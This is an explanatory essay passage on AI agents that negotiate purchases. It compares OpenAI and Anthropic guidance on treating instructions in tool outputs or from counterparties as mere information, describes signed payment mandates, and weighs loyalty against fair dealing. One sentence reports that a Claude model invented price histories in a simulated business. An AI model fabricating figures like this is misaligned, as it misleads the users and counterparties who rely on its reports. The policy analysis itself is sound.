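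The two companies agree more closely about instructions from a counterparty. OpenAI's document gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, files or tool outputs, so the model should treat them as information. Anthropic's document treats instructions from people and agents that Claude doesn't represent the same way. Claude should be courteous to other agents that are courteous in return, and can become suspicious once they show bad intent. A negotiating agent needs some caution before then, because even a polite seller has a reason to exaggerate.

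These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories in a simulated business months after Anthropic published its constitution. A user who cares about honesty can't rely on the published rules alone, and neither can a seller deciding whether to believe the user's agent.

Anthropic seems to be working on more specific rules. According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times reported in October 2026 that the company had consulted law firms, citing two people who know its thinking. One person familiar with the work also described research into "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, which would cover check-backs and suspicion of other agents. Someone else close to the company described the signed mandate. Anthropic declined to comment.

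According to Colliander, the planned uses include haggling over goods, customer service disputes and pay negotiations. The same norms may not suit all three. An employee will work with her manager for years after a pay negotiation, so being caught bluffing could hurt her more than it would hurt someone buying a bicycle. Lawyers can advise Anthropic on such judgements, but their professional rules permit a kind of bluff that Claude's constitution seems to forbid. Anthropic would have to decide which standard its agents follow.

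### What a signed mandate records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as Google described it in September 2025, uses signed mandates. A user who won't be present for a purchase signs her conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a time limit, and the agent can then complete a purchase that meets them. The signature is cryptographic, so checking it reveals any later change to the text. If she signed a limit of $80, neither she nor the seller can later claim it was a different amount.

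The record helps only if someone checks it before the buyer pays. Even then, a blocked payment doesn't necessarily undo a contract. The agent could write "Deal at $95" in the chat, the payment system could refuse the $95, and the seller could still argue that the buyer owes it. A marketplace should therefore state in its terms of use that no deal between agents is binding until the software has checked it against the mandate. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law would allow such a procedure, because it lets the parties agree on how to attribute an agent's actions.

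The seller's agent shouldn't be able to read the signed limit during the negotiation. The payment provider could instead compare the agreed price with the limit and report only that the purchase is allowed.

A payment mandate also leaves out most of the bargaining, such as what the agent disclosed and whether it bluffed. It may also record a misunderstanding. If the buyer meant $80 including delivery but signed "$80", her signature doesn't show what she meant. The document that Anthropic has reportedly explored could go further by including rules of conduct, but software can check a price far more easily than whether an agent was misleading.

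### Loyalty and fair dealing

Two agents that obey the law and tell no lies can still differ over how far to press an advantage. The case for pressing every lawful advantage starts with the user, who chose an agent expecting it to work for her. A retailer's agent won't return any favours. If her agent lets the retailer keep $5 to be considerate, the developer has given away her money without asking. She probably won't notice, and she may need the $5 far more than the retailer does. Legislators, who answer to voters, can decide what protection the other side deserves.

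This argument is strong against hidden generosity. But it relies on the law to protect the counterparty, and the law does little in small trades. Suppose a buyer's agent keeps pressing a seller's weak agent until it accepts $20 for the bicycle. The seller is $30 worse off than with the dealer, but few people would go to court over $30. The rules also developed among people, who get tired of asking, while an agent can ask a thousand times. Ruthlessness doesn't seem to benefit the user much either. It gained only 0.02 points in Project Swap, and warm agents closed more deals in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition.

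The case for limiting harm to the counterparty is strongest when people trade with each other. Someone who buys and sells equally often will gain from other agents' mistakes about as often as she loses from her own agent's. Suppose one deal in 20 goes $30 wrong for one side, and each of these deals causes an argument that costs the two people $10 in total. Over time her $30 gains and losses cancel out, but the arguments cost each side an average of 25 cents per deal. If no agent exploited obvious failures, she would be slightly better off and much less exposed to unexpected losses.

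That reasoning doesn't extend to retailers, since hardly anyone sells to them as often as they buy from them. A broad duty of kindness is also easy to exploit. If a buyer's agent adds $10 whenever a seller pleads hardship, sellers' agents will soon learn to plead it every time. If one seller in 20 is really in difficulty, $190 of every $200 given away goes to sellers who aren't. An agent can't check a story about a sick mother, and its principal may not want to pay extra even if the story is true.

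A narrower duty avoids this problem by relying on what the agent can see. If a seller's agent suddenly accepts $5 for a bicycle it had listed at $75, the buyer's agent should ask it to confirm the price with the seller. Courts in many countries already refuse to hold a seller to an offer that the buyer knew was a mistake. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller of hare skins quoted a price per pound where the trade normally used a price per piece, and the buyer couldn't enforce the bargain. Even an agent that serves only the buyer therefore has a reason to ask, because she might have to give the bicycle back.
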